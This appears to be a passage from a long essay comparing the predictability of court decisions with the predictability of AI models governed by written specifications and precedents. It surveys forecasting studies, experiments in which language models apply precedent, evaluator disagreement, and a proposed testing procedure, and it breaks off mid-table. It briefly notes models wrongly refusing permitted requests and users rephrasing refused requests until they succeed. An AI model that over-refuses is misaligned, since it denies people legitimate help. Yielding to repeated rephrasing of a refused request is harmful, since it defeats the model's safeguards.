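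A justice's questions can help a model predict her vote even if they did not influence it. After reading the briefs, she may ask hostile questions because of her politics or because she thinks a precedent settles the case, and the questions would be equally useful for prediction either way. Stiglitz's comparison removes the transcripts but keeps the briefs and the lower court's ruling, so it cannot show how much the precedents discussed in those documents contribute to the forecasts.

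Ideology helps predict justices' votes, though less neatly than the attitudinal model implies. If justices simply voted their preferences, those at the ideological extremes should be the easiest to predict. Stiglitz's model correctly predicted 86 percent of the votes of Sotomayor and Jackson, the most liberal justices. But it predicted only 67 percent of Alito's votes and 70 percent of Thomas's, the most conservative justices, compared with 77 percent for the less conservative Roberts.

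Two of the model's errors that term involved Alito and Thomas. In Thompson v. United States, it predicted that they would uphold a conviction for making false statements to a federal bank regulator, presumably because they seldom side with criminal defendants. They voted to reverse because the statute punishes only false statements, not ones that are merely misleading. In Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton, it predicted that they would vote against a Texas law requiring pornography websites to check visitors' ages, but they voted to uphold it. Stiglitz suspects that the model gave too much weight to their politics in Thompson and to their usual free-speech arguments in Paxton.

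Cases decided 6–3 were among the easiest to forecast. The model predicted the winner in eight of nine, compared with six of ten decided 7–2. Stiglitz attributes this to the justices dividing along familiar ideological lines. The same explanation fits his finding that the model got 90 percent of June cases right, against 67 percent of those decided from March to May. The Court issues many of its most contested rulings in June. A controversial case can therefore be easier to forecast than a dull dispute over the wording of a statute, on which the justices have no strong views beforehand. Muzyka likewise found technical statutory cases harder than prominent constitutional ones.

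The areas of law also differed, although the numbers are small:

| Area of law | Cases right | Votes right |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal procedure | 6 of 10 | 69% |
| Economic activity | 12 of 16 | 71% |
| First Amendment | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Judicial power | 11 of 12 | 77% |
| Civil rights | 8 of 8 | 75% |
| Due process | 3 of 3 | 88% |

Stiglitz suggests that low accuracy in criminal procedure may mean judges have more discretion there. He concedes that defendants facing prison may pursue doubtful claims that a business would settle, which would make the law in this area look less predictable than it is. The low accuracy could also be due to chance. If the model's ten errors had fallen at random among the 56 cases, criminal procedure would have had at least four of them about one time in 15, and with six areas to compare, one was likely to look bad by chance alone.

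He also argues that law can guide people only if they can foresee it, and that accuracy above 80 percent on the Court's difficult cases suggests the legal system does this reasonably well. But people need guidance when they act, years before the justices ask any questions, and without the oral argument the model does no better than a rule that ignores the case. A better defence of his conclusion is that most disputes never reach the Supreme Court, and if most appeals are easy, as many judges say, forecasts of ordinary cases should be far more accurate than forecasts of the Court's.

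### Human rights cases, custody disputes and lawyers' own forecasts

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether governments have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. *DRAssist* (2025) reports that Medvedeva and colleagues trained a model on short sequences of words in the court's judgments and reached an average accuracy of 75 percent. They used equal numbers of cases with violations and without, so the baseline was 50 percent. When they trained on older cases and tested on newer ones, average accuracy fell to between 58 and 68 percent.

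The text of a published judgment also leaks information about the result. Its drafters know who won by the time it appears, and the court's summary of the facts may describe those that mattered to the decision more fully than the others. A lawyer preparing an application has no such summary, and a model that depends on it is classifying finished judgments, which is much easier than forecasting.

Medvedeva and colleagues correctly predicted 65 percent of case outcomes using only the judges' surnames. The judge elected for the country being sued normally sits on the case, so the surnames identify the country, and some countries lose much more often than others. The result therefore does not prove that the bench determines the outcome.

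Split votes raise a separate calibration problem. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu et al., 2024) collected the European judges' votes and found that they matched the models' confidence only to a limited extent. A model may be confident about a case that divided the judges or doubtful about a unanimous one, so its confidence is a poor guide to how close a case is.

*The Judge Variable* examines whether knowing the individual judge improves predictions, using about 19,000 French appeal court rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. It anonymizes the judges because French law forbids using their names to analyse or predict their decisions. A model trained on all the judges' rulings scored about 83 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both false alarms and missed cases. The best models trained on a single judge's rulings scored about 93, although the general model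 had 20 to 100 times as much data. The single-judge models did not work well for other judges.

French judges all apply the same civil code, so the result suggests that individual judges exercise their discretion in stable ways. The comparison somewhat favours the single-judge models because it compares the best of them with one general model. A judge who almost always orders the same arrangement is also easy to predict, so each model should have to be more accurate than always guessing that judge's usual ruling.

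Litigants already try to predict outcomes from the judges assigned to a case. The D.C. Circuit began announcing its panels earlier, and Judge Edwards, who had defended appellate judging as principled, acknowledged that some parties might settle to avoid certain panels. He still disputed that the panel affected the result.

Lawyers forecast their own cases poorly, even though they know the precedents, the evidence and often the judge. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked 481 American lawyers with cases due for trial to name the least they would consider a success and to estimate their chance of achieving it. Of these lawyers, 44 percent did worse than their goal, 32 percent matched it and 24 percent did better. The lawyers were overconfident overall, and those with more experience were no better calibrated. Some of this overconfidence may come from selection,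 since a dispute is more likely to head for trial if at least one lawyer is too optimistic.

### Accurate forecasts without precedent

Ruger's trees use six facts, none of which describes a precedent, but they predicted the winner more often than legal experts did. *DRAssist* describes an even simpler method, by Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, which predicts one justice's vote from the other eight votes in the same case and the past votes of all nine justices. It ignores what the case is about and predicts 83 percent of votes correctly. Nobody could use it before a decision, because it needs the other eight votes, but it shows how much of the pattern in the justices' votes a researcher can recover without any law. Shared politics or shared ways of reading precedents could produce that pattern.

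SCOTUSbot correctly predicted that Slaughter would lose, although The Economist thought she appeared to have the stronger argument because of the statute and the 1935 decision supporting it. But in Thompson, the model mispredicted Alito's and Thomas's votes, apparently because the words of the statute mattered more to them than their usual attitude to defendants. Legal constraint can therefore lower a model's accuracy if the model has mostly learned the justices' politics.

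A more direct test would copy Stiglitz's experiment with oral argument by training one model with the relevant precedents and another without them, then comparing their forecasts on later cases. A gain in accuracy would show that precedents contain useful information, though some of it might be about which side conservatives favour. The absence of a gain would be even harder to interpret. If every judge always obeyed a clear precedent, every case it covers would have the same outcome. The model could learn to predict that outcome from the area of law alone, and adding the precedent would not improve its forecasts.

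## Giving language models precedents to apply

Forecasters such as Stiglitz train models to predict what judges will do. Other researchers have given language models law or precedents and asked them to decide cases themselves. Working with precedent involves following a precedent that clearly covers the case, choosing the relevant precedents from thousands, and extending a precedent to a kind of case the earlier court did not consider. A model may be good at one of these and bad at another. Researchers have most often tested whether models can follow precedents, and have hardly tested whether they can extend them.

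### GPT-4o and the war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the mock war-crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to federal judges, again varying the precedent and the defendant's character. GPT-4o's rulings depended strongly on the precedent and not on sympathy for the defendant. In this it resembled the law students who had decided the same appeal, not the judges.

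Posner and Saran then tried to make the model decide more like the judges. One prompt asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and another told it to take sympathy into account, but it kept following the precedent. When the model mentioned the sympathetic facts, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary drafted by the language model Claude and edited by Posner and Saran.

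This is good evidence that GPT-4o acts on a precedent when a researcher supplies one. It is not a clean test of whether the model follows precedent, because neither precedent was directly on point. A model that frees the defendant because of the dictum in Vasiljević has given a lot of weight to a passing remark, which a careful lawyer might not do. Repeated runs of one model are also a poor substitute for separate judges, because all the runs will share any quirk in how GPT-4o reads this file.

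Precedents seem to matter less to models when a written rule already gives the answer. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to do justice, they disregarded the rules. The humans balanced the two. Precedents influenced the humans but had little effect on the models. GPT-4o took part in both studies, so the difference in results probably comes from what the precedent added. In the war-crimes appeal, the precedent supplied the legal test that the outcome depended on.

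### GPT-5 and the choice-of-law case

In 2026 Posner and Saran repeated the exercise with Klerman and Spamann's car-accident case in *Silicon Formalism*, which compares GPT-5 with the 61 federal judges. Posner and Saran varied the type of legal test, how sympathetic the parties were and the place of the accident, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52 percent of the time for the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors.

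The judges' score is about what one would expect if many of them paid little attention to the choice-of-law question. The result the law favoured was random, so a judge who always awarded full compensation, as many seemed inclined to do, would have been right about half the time.

Like Klerman and Spamann, Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error. They concede that this may be unfair to judges working under a standard, who are supposed to weigh a dispute's connections for themselves. The comparison is therefore more convincing for the rule than for the standard.

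Posner does not conclude that GPT-5 is the better judge. In an April 2026 lecture, summarized in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He and Saran think experienced judges sometimes depart from the rules because following them would be unjust. Posner also doubts that the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its decision. That worry is fair, but it also applies to people, as the judges' written reasons in the war-crimes appeal showed.

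Rigidity helps a litigant who only wants to predict the ruling, since a model that always applies the rule is predictable to anyone who knows it. But this case was easy to predict because the only question was which of two states' laws applied. It tests whether a model follows the law it is told to apply, but doesn't test whether the model can find the relevant precedents.

Judges were much less impressed by models' answers to a broader exam. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), experienced members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber assessed GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Polish model on the chamber's qualifying exam. They found "cardinal errors" of legal logic, even in routine interpretation of statutes. The difference could be due to either the harder task or the weaker models, which are older than GPT-5.

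### Past decisions in place of written rules

Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang, computer scientists at the University of Washington, ran an early test of choosing precedents in *Case Law Grounding* (2025), which first circulated in 2023. They gave people and language models past decisions as guidance instead of written rules. One task was to decide whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities. The other was to rate how toxic a social media post was on a five-point scale. The ratings had to match those of two groups, people who had only seen online toxicity and people who had also been its target.

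Their method has three steps:

1. Software converts the text of each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that cases with similar meanings end up close together. It then retrieves the 15 past cases closest to the new one.
2. A person or a model reads each retrieved case and marks it either as a precedent or as inapplicable because of a critical difference.
3. The decisions in the cases marked as precedents determine the result.

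Other participants, and the models in a separate run, got the written guidelines instead. Chen and Zhang measured accuracy as the share of decisions that matched those on record for that community or group. The table shows how many percentage points higher accuracy was with past decisions than with written guidelines.

| Community or group | Gain for people | Gain for models |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen toxicity, not targeted | 16.7 | 23.6 |
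| Had seen toxicity and been targeted | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Reddit's Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Reddit's Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Reddit's AmItheAsshole | 3.3 | 10.6 |

The gains in the last row could easily be due to chance. Chen and Zhang suggest that moderators of AmItheAsshole, where users ask whether they behaved badly, tolerate so much that precedents have fewer ambiguous decisions to clarify.

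In the other four groups, precedents reliably improved accuracy only when they were binding. When Chen and Zhang let the human participants make a final decision that could depart from the precedents they had just marked, these free decisions were not reliably more accurate than decisions under the written rules. This is probably because people who decide freely fall back on their own standards, while a count of precedents reflects the community's. Chen and Zhang did not test free decisions by models, because the precedents would not all fit into one prompt.

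Retrieving more cases helped less consistently. If the software retrieves only one or three cases, it may find none with the right outcome, and a small change in the ranking can reverse the result. Accuracy levelled off at about three cases in one group and five in another, but was still rising at ten for Games. Chen and Zhang call retrieving more cases beneficial, but they found no significant difference between one retrieval size and the next.

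Past decisions had an advantage in this test because they show how a community's moderators behave in practice, which the guidelines may not. Chen and Zhang also drew the precedents and the test cases at random from the same collection, so the new cases resembled the old ones. The study therefore tested whether models could choose and follow precedents, but not whether they could extend them to unfamiliar kinds of cases.

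Past decisions do less well against detailed rules. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared the two on posts from Bluesky, a social network with a policy of about 3,000 words. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.60 with the written policy and 0.59 with the best selection of past decisions. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed violations and false alarms. Only about 27 of the posts were violations, so the gap is roughly one extra false alarm. Past decisions cost about three times as much to use. Chen and Zhang's precedents may have helped mainly by supplying detail that the communities' guidelines left out.

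Overall scores can also be misleading about what a model has learned from precedents. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), a small model scored 48 out of 100 when given all of a Reddit community's written rules and 58 when given five similar past decisions. A system that never removed anything would have scored 50. With the past decisions, the model's score on permitted comments rose from 61 to 90, but its score on comments that broke a rule fell from 35 to 27. It had mostly become more willing to leave comments up.

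### What a model takes from a past case

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested how models use precedents by changing the recorded decisions and the facts separately. They gave newer models a refund or insurance policy, a customer's request and three similar past cases. The requests were close calls that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied when it had the policy but no past cases.

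In one request, a customer wanted a refund for a game after an update removed the advertised co-operative mode. He had bought it nine days earlier and played for three hours. The policy guaranteed refunds only for less than two hours of play and left other requests to discretion. The three past cases involved the same complaint but weaker claims. One of those customers had owned the game for 200 days and played for 120 hours. DeepSeek approved the new request in none of six tries when the records showed that the company had denied all three past requests, and every time when they showed that it had approved them.

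Across 65 such requests, switching the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 42 percentage points for DeepSeek and 33 for GPT-5.6 Luna. On a separate set of invented policies, the increases were 54 points for DeepSeek and 31 each for Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

These effects are large, but someone who treats the records as binding should behave in much the same way. If the company refunded a customer after 200 days, it should refund one with a stronger claim. Suppose a clerk would approve half of these close calls on the policy alone. She would approve all of them if she saw that the company had approved three weaker requests, but still only half if it had denied three weaker requests, since those denials reveal little about a stronger one. The difference is 50 percentage points, not far from DeepSeek's 42. But the models were instructed to apply the written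 criteria, not to treat the past cases as binding.

The facts of the past cases affected DeepSeek's decisions even when the records gave no outcomes. This is harder to defend, because an undecided case is not a precedent. DeepSeek approved requests 26 percentage points less often when they appeared beside three strong cases than beside three weak ones, perhaps because the requests looked worse by comparison. Yao and colleagues asked three people to judge 40 of the requests. The effect was about the same whether these people would have approved or denied the request, so it was not steering the model towards the right answer.

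To predict a decision, a litigant before such a system would need to know which past cases the search will return, as well as what the policy says. A wrongly recorded decision could also spread to similar requests. This risk is more direct in a system like the one in *Case as Judge* (2026), which moderates content without asking a language model to decide. Each past case that is similar enough counts as one vote, which is a very strict form of binding precedent. The operator overrules past cases, and so changes the policy, by relabelling them.

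### Recognizing which differences matter

Copying the outcome of a similar case is a mistake if the cases differ in a way that matters. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-5 and five other models could recognize such differences between American trade-secret cases. They reduced each case to four facts, each favouring one side, and used 253 pairs of cases for each task.

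Zhang and colleagues call a difference a distinction if it makes the new case weaker for the side that won the precedent. If a company won partly because its staff had signed confidentiality agreements, the lack of such agreements in the new case is a distinction. But if the new company kept its secret in a locked room, it can reply that the locks also show an effort to protect the secret. A distinction is significant only if the other side can argue that it matters and no such reply is available.

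All the models listed the distinctions perfectly. The reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, were right 65 to 92 percent of the time about whether one side could stress a given distinction and the other could play it down. They succeeded in listing every significant distinction between two cases only 11 to 34 percent of the time.

The scoring was strict, since one missing or extra item made the whole list wrong, and newer models may do much better. But the researchers supplied the rules for which facts can stand in for others, and lawyers in a real dispute would argue about those rules too. A model's ability to spot differences is therefore poor evidence that it can choose the right precedent.

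### Answers that change with the wording

A model's reading of the law is hard to rely on if it depends on how someone phrases the question. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, put 138 insurance disputes to 15 models in nine wordings. One dispute was about whether a driver's cover for car accessories included a damaged navigation device. The wordings ranged from a plain yes-or-no question to asking whether the model disagreed that the driver was not covered. Models gave the same answer to all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute.

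Requiring the same answer to all nine wordings is a demanding standard, especially when some contain double negatives. A more informative measure is how often two wordings of the same question get the same answer. The published counts imply a rate of 69 percent for GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, and 56 percent for a large Llama model trained to follow instructions, compared with 50 percent for coin tosses. Even without the four most troublesome wordings, only about a third of the combinations were unanimous, so a lawyer might be able to get the answer she wanted by rewording the question.

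The study includes no reasoning models and its prompts contain no precedents, so it does not directly test any of the three skills. It does show how inconsistently these models interpret a legal text without help. Purushothama and colleagues also describe work by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who asked commercial models with a reasoning step which side should win a case. The same model sometimes gave different answers to an identical prompt.

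Later evidence suggests that the problem has persisted but varies by task. *JudgeSense* (2026) tests 25 models that evaluate text, on general rather than legal tasks. It measures how often a model gives the same judgment when the wording changes and when it stays the same, a baseline that the insurance study lacked. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, but the drop was large enough to matter in practice on only two.

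Katz and Zamir nevertheless found much less variation in models' decisions than in people's. Both results can be true if a model answers the same prompt consistently but changes its answer when the prompt is reworded. A court that always used the same prompt would then look very consistent, although a different prompt might have reversed many of its rulings.

### Cases that the text does not cover

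None of these experiments cleanly tests whether a model can extend a precedent to a new kind of case. The war-crimes appeal comes closest, because applying Šainović to a commander who sent supplies from another country extends it beyond its facts, but there is no agreed answer to check the model's vote against. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that a recorded decision may have little effect on less similar cases. When the three past cases resembled a different request under the same policy, switching their decisions moved DeepSeek's approvals by only 9 points, compared with 43 for near-copies. A careful judge might also give such cases less weight, so the smaller effect may be sensible.

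Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, tested whether readers could correctly fill a gap in a contract. They removed a negotiated term from real contracts, described an event that would have triggered it, and asked readers to predict the term from the rest of the contract. Laypeople were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59 percent of the time and language models 88 percent of the time. Different models with different prompts kept giving the same answer, which is better evidence of stability than the insurance disputes provide.

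The models were nearly perfect when the missing term was commercially normal. When the parties had agreed to something unusual, the models were right only about 60 percent of the time, which was still better than every human group. Extending a precedent to a new case is harder to score, because the earlier court never wrote an answer for that case that a researcher could hide and ask the model to recover.

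Models can also agree with one another on points that the rules leave open. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Where the grading rules prescribed how to mark, all 29 agreed closely. Where the rules left examiners to judge the quality of the reasoning, the examiners split two to one between reasonable readings, and 22 of the models gave marks in or near the majority's range. Someone who picked a model because it agreed with the examiners would therefore get the majority's reading on a point that the rules had left open.

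## Estimating how predictable decided cases can make an AI system

Language models can apply a precedent they are given, at least when it clearly covers the case. Some lawyers and computer scientists want to make decided cases part of an AI specification, a written statement of how a model should behave. People could then read past decisions to predict what the model will do. The court studies give a rough idea of how well that might work, and developers can run experiments on a model that would be impossible to run on a court.

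### Specifying behavior with cases

Developers who write down how a model should behave mostly write principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model judges which of two answers better fits a principle such as fairness, and the developer trains on those judgments. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, objects that "fairness" then means whatever the model absorbed from its training data, so nobody can predict how it will apply to a new situation. Decided cases would narrow the meaning, because a model could look for a pattern in how people resolved disputes about fairness. The people who chose the cases should then find the model's answers easier to predict.

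Caputo builds on work by a University of Washington group that includes Quan Ze Chen, who ran the Reddit experiments with past moderation decisions. The group takes a question from a legal-advice forum, such as a request for a legal strategy for a mobile game company, and drafts several possible AI responses. Legal experts say which response they prefer and what facts would change their minds, such as many users being minors. A language model then writes variants of the question that change only that fact, and members of the public judge the responses. These judged variants would serve as precedents, but the group had not yet trained a model on them when Caputo wrote.

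Caputo concedes that any case resembles any other in countless ways, and that the cases alone don't show which resemblances matter. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a father who takes off his hat in church to teach his son how to behave. The son can't tell from the act alone which parts of it to copy. For the same reason, nobody can fully predict how a model will extend its precedents, and writing enough cases to cover nearly every situation is impractical. Caputo recommends combining principles with cases that the public has decided. If people who start from different principles choose the same answer in a case, that case can guide the model even though they disagree about the reasons.

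The claim that decided cases make outcomes more predictable is plausible, but Caputo does not test it. The Reddit experiments support it only for new cases that closely resemble the decided ones.

Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, focuses more on legitimacy. He proposes that citizens help draft a constitution that developers must use to train every leading model in their jurisdiction. A repository of "AI constitutional precedents" would show how it applies. A precedent might be a finding that a lending system discriminated by refusing qualified applicants from minority neighborhoods, and later models would learn from it. A model could also cite the precedents behind a decision, and people could reply that those cases were different or wrong. That only works if the cited precedents actually produced the decision, and written reasons can leave out an important influence, as they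 seemed to in the war-crimes experiment.

Abiri accepts that precedents are more useful for training new models than for governing deployed ones, because developers can't constantly retrain a model that is already in use.

### Worked examples in current specifications

OpenAI's Model Spec contains short examples, each with a prompt and usually both an acceptable and an unacceptable answer. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The acceptable answer provides the plan, and the unacceptable one first asks the user to justify the business ethically. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the document to a constitution that also needs something like case law. The company keeps the number of examples small and prefers hard prompts near an important boundary.

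These examples differ from precedents because the people who write the rules also invent the cases, so no dispute forces them to address situations they would rather avoid. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, complained in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that many examples in the 2025 version were too convenient, with several considerations all supporting the same answer. Readers can learn very little from such examples about the next hard case.

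*Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that Anthropic generally favors "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures". Anthropic acknowledges that rules can make a model more predictable and easier to test, but thinks clear rules make most sense in certain situations, such as when errors would be so serious that predictability becomes critical. It keeps them for a few "hard constraints", things the model should never do. Shany notes in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the document also includes examples of how to decide.

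Anthropic also uses the constitution to generate synthetic training data, according to The Decoder. The model may therefore learn from many more cases than the document contains. Those cases can shape its behavior, but someone who has only the constitution can't use them to predict what the model will do.

### How far readers of the same text disagree

A specification can't make a model's behavior predictable to all careful readers if they disagree about what it requires. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of disagreement. The study rewrote 56 principles from an earlier Anthropic constitution as requirements and asked five open-source models whether the responses in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.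 For two rules, this happened in more than 85 percent of conversations. One required a response to "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other required it to show a desire only for humanity's benefit.

A panel of five models splits more often than two judges do. If one model dissents, four of the ten possible pairs disagree, and if the vote is three to two, six pairs do. If the panel splits in 85 percent of conversations, two randomly chosen models would disagree in 34 to 51 percent of all conversations. That is close to the 29 to 52 percent that Fischman calculated for New York judges hearing Chinese asylum claims.

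Some of this disagreement probably comes from how the researchers rewrote the principles. Anthropic's originals asked which of two answers was better, whereas the new versions set a requirement that every answer must meet. If a chatbot helps someone fix a spreadsheet, a literal reader would say the reply doesn't "clearly recognize" a right to equality, while another would say the reply complies because the rule has nothing to do with spreadsheets. The rule is ambiguous in such cases, but that matters little to the user.

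One of the revisions that He and colleagues tested fits this explanation. They had a language model reword five unclear rules, and checked each version with a judge model instructed to read it in 12 different ways. They scored disagreement from 0, when all readings lead to the same answer, to 1, when the readings split evenly. A rule that responses must "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery scored 0.265. Reworded to say that responses must not "promote or condone" them, it scored 0.027. The spreadsheet reply now clearly complies. Most of the people who checked the final revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but the new rule no longer requires responses to speak against torture, only not to support it.

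Shared interpretive guidance also reduced disagreement. For the five rules that divided the panel most, He and colleagues told all five models to use the same reading strategy, such as a narrow or a broad one, adapted from the principles courts use to interpret statutes. Disagreement on each rule was at or near its highest when the models had no strategy. The effect varied by rule, though, and only a few strategies worked for the one about humanity's benefit.

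Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) studied OpenAI's full specification in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values. In one, a user wants a paragraph with no caveats promising their company's board that moving to the cloud will save 50 percent. They gave the specification to Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked each to judge 5,000 responses by OpenAI models.

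Claude flagged 48 percent of the responses as problematic, and the other two evaluators flagged about 36 percent each. Pairs of evaluators agreed on 68 to 77 percent of the responses, or 72 percent on average. Random flagging at the same overall rate would produce about 52 percent agreement. The study's measure of agreement, Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

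In one case, a parent who rejected evolution and climate change wanted a homeschool science curriculum without them, and an OpenAI model wrote one. o3 identified nothing false in it, but Claude judged that deliberately omitting established theories violated the factual accuracy requirement. A precedent about deliberate omissions would settle the disagreement.

The precedent might not settle the next case. OpenAI's models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider the refusal a violation, partly because of the tobacco example, which also concerns a threat to public health. But a lawyer could easily distinguish the two cases, since the vaccine essay would contain false claims and a tobacco company's business plan doesn't have to.

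The researchers designed these requests to be difficult, so the disagreement is weak evidence about everyday use. The requests resemble the cases on the Supreme Court's docket in their difficulty. More recent models may also agree more often.

### Which findings about courts carry over

Two asylum applicants in the same courthouse may face very different judges, but this source of unpredictability mostly disappears when one model answers everyone. A smaller element of chance remains because developers usually add some randomness to a model's choice of words, and rewording a question can change the answer.

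The comparison with judges also obscures a drawback of uniformity. A strict asylum judge affects only that judge's own applicants, whereas a model repeats its misreading in every similar conversation. If a misreading affects one answer in 1,000, ten million answers will repeat the same mistake 10,000 times. The model could be perfectly consistent and still wrong each time, like Fischman's two imaginary judges.

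Replacing an AI model with a new version is like replacing every judge on a court at once, whereas eight of the nine justices stayed when Justice Barrett replaced Justice Ginsburg. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, graded six OpenAI models on 596 short conversations that test the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. Although the last two rates are close, by Fischman's limits two models with those rates could have received different verdicts on as few as 12 of the conversations or as many as 143. A user who relied on the old version's answers needs to know how many verdicts changed.

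Developers have an advantage over the senators who confirm judges. They can test a new version of an AI system on every old case before releasing it, while Supreme Court nominees usually decline to say how they would vote.

Training and appeals both correct mistakes, but in different ways. On appeal, the losing party brings the case, and a higher court can change the result for that party and give reasons that bind lower courts in later cases. In training, the developer chooses the examples and adjusts the model, which doesn't help the person who received the bad answer. The adjustment can also change answers to unrelated questions. OpenAI warns that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave unexpectedly in new situations.

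The appeals system also depends on losing litigants to challenge wrong decisions. A user can complain when a model wrongly refuses a request, but if the model wrongly helps a user harm someone else, the user has no reason to complain and the victim may never learn of the conversation.

The strong evidence that lower courts obey higher ones doesn't by itself show that AI systems will follow precedent. Judges seem to obey partly out of a sense of duty, and we have no good reason to assume that a model would follow precedent for the same reason. The tests in which models followed the precedents they were given are better evidence.

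Two problems with precedent in the courts apply almost unchanged to AI systems. First, precedent seldom settles the facts about a particular person. A model rarely has reliable information about who its user is or what the user will do with the answer, so a precedent that allows certain information for legitimate research doesn't settle whether this user is a researcher. Second, people adapt to the rules, as lawyers do when a court recognizes an exception. Users can do this far more easily, since a litigant generally gets one trial and a user can rephrase a refused request many times.

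### A procedure for testing decided cases

A developer could measure how much its precedents contribute to predictability in five steps.

1. **Hold out cases.** Set aside cases that arose after the precedents, including some of a kind that the precedents don't address. A random sample from the same collection as the precedents would be too easy a test. Sample ordinary requests in proportion to actual use, and collect difficult ones separately.
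2. **Have several evaluators judge them.** People and models from different developers should read the specification and the precedents, then say what the model ought to do before seeing what it did. Give them some cases twice, to learn how often they disagree with themselves.
3. **Remove or reverse a precedent.** Run the model with the precedent, without it, and with the opposite outcome. Count the changed answers separately for cases that the precedent covers and cases that it should not affect.
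4. **Check calibration.** Ask people who have read the precedents to state the probability of each answer, and ask a second group who have read only the rules to do the same. Compare both with someone who always guesses the model's most common answer.
5. **Repeat after every update.** Use the same cases and evaluators, and count how many individual answers changed as well as the overall score.

The evaluators in the second step need to be able to say that the text leaves a case open. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 language models to choose between values and between actions, and let them answer "depends" or "equal preference". Some models gave one of these answers in nearly every case, though a forced choice would have made them look decisive. Ideally, evaluators would record both whether they think a case is open and which answer they would choose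 if they had to.

The choice of grader also matters. Guo and Wolfe used GPT-5 Thinking as their automated grader, and it was also the model with the highest score. That may be a coincidence, but a model might well favor answers that reflect its own reading of the text. Guo and Wolfe also gave the grader a short note for each conversation explaining what would count as compliance, because this made the grading more accurate. Such notes are sensible for checking whether a model does what its developer intended, but evaluators should work without them to learn how well the text alone guides a reader.

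The third step is to remove or reverse the precedent and count how many of the system's answers change. Researchers could only approximate this experiment with judges, by following dissenters into later cases or writing mock appeals. It is easy to run if the precedent is in the prompt. If the developer used the precedent in training, it would need to train a second copy of the model without it, which may be practical only for small models. The experiment also needs a control, because some answers may change when the developer runs the same prompt again. If 6 answers in 100 change on a rerun and 40 change when the precedent is reversed, the reversal is probably responsible for about 34 of the 40.

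Adding text to a prompt may not change a model's choices as intended. Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own ranking of 16 values and then asked it to resolve dilemmas. Including the ranking didn't reliably make the model's choices match it, and often made the match worse.

The comparison in the fourth step measures how much the precedents help the people who have to rely on them. If the group that read the precedents forecasts no better than the group that read only the rules, the precedents haven't made the model more predictable to readers, even if they have changed its behavior.

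Model updates are harder to interpret if the specification changes too. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a revision in August 2026 that, among other things, clarified how assistants should handle false premises. A developer can separate the effects of the two changes by grading the new model against both the old and new specifications. It should also keep some test cases secret so that they don't end up in the next model's training data.

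A perfect test score doesn't rule out rare failures. If a model makes no mistakes in 600 randomly chosen cases, its true error rate could still be about 0.5 percent, or 5,000 mistakes in a million cases.

### The ceiling on agreement

The evaluators' disagreement sets a limit on how well any model can do. Suppose two evaluators give yes-or-no answers to 100 cases and disagree about 20. A model can match both of them on the other 80. On each of the 20, whatever it answers, it matches one evaluator and contradicts the other. The most it can achieve is 80 + 80 + 20 = 180 matches out of 200, or 90 percent. In general, if two evaluators disagree on a share d of the cases,

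highest possible average agreement = 1 − d/2

If two evaluators agree with each other in 80 percent of cases, a model's average agreement with them can't exceed 90 percent. It could reach that limit by agreeing with one evaluator every time and with the other 80 percent of the time. With a larger panel, a model gets the highest average agreement by matching the majority in every case.

| Evaluators | How often two of them disagree | Highest possible average agreement |
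|---|---|---|
| Two, in the example | 20% | 90% |
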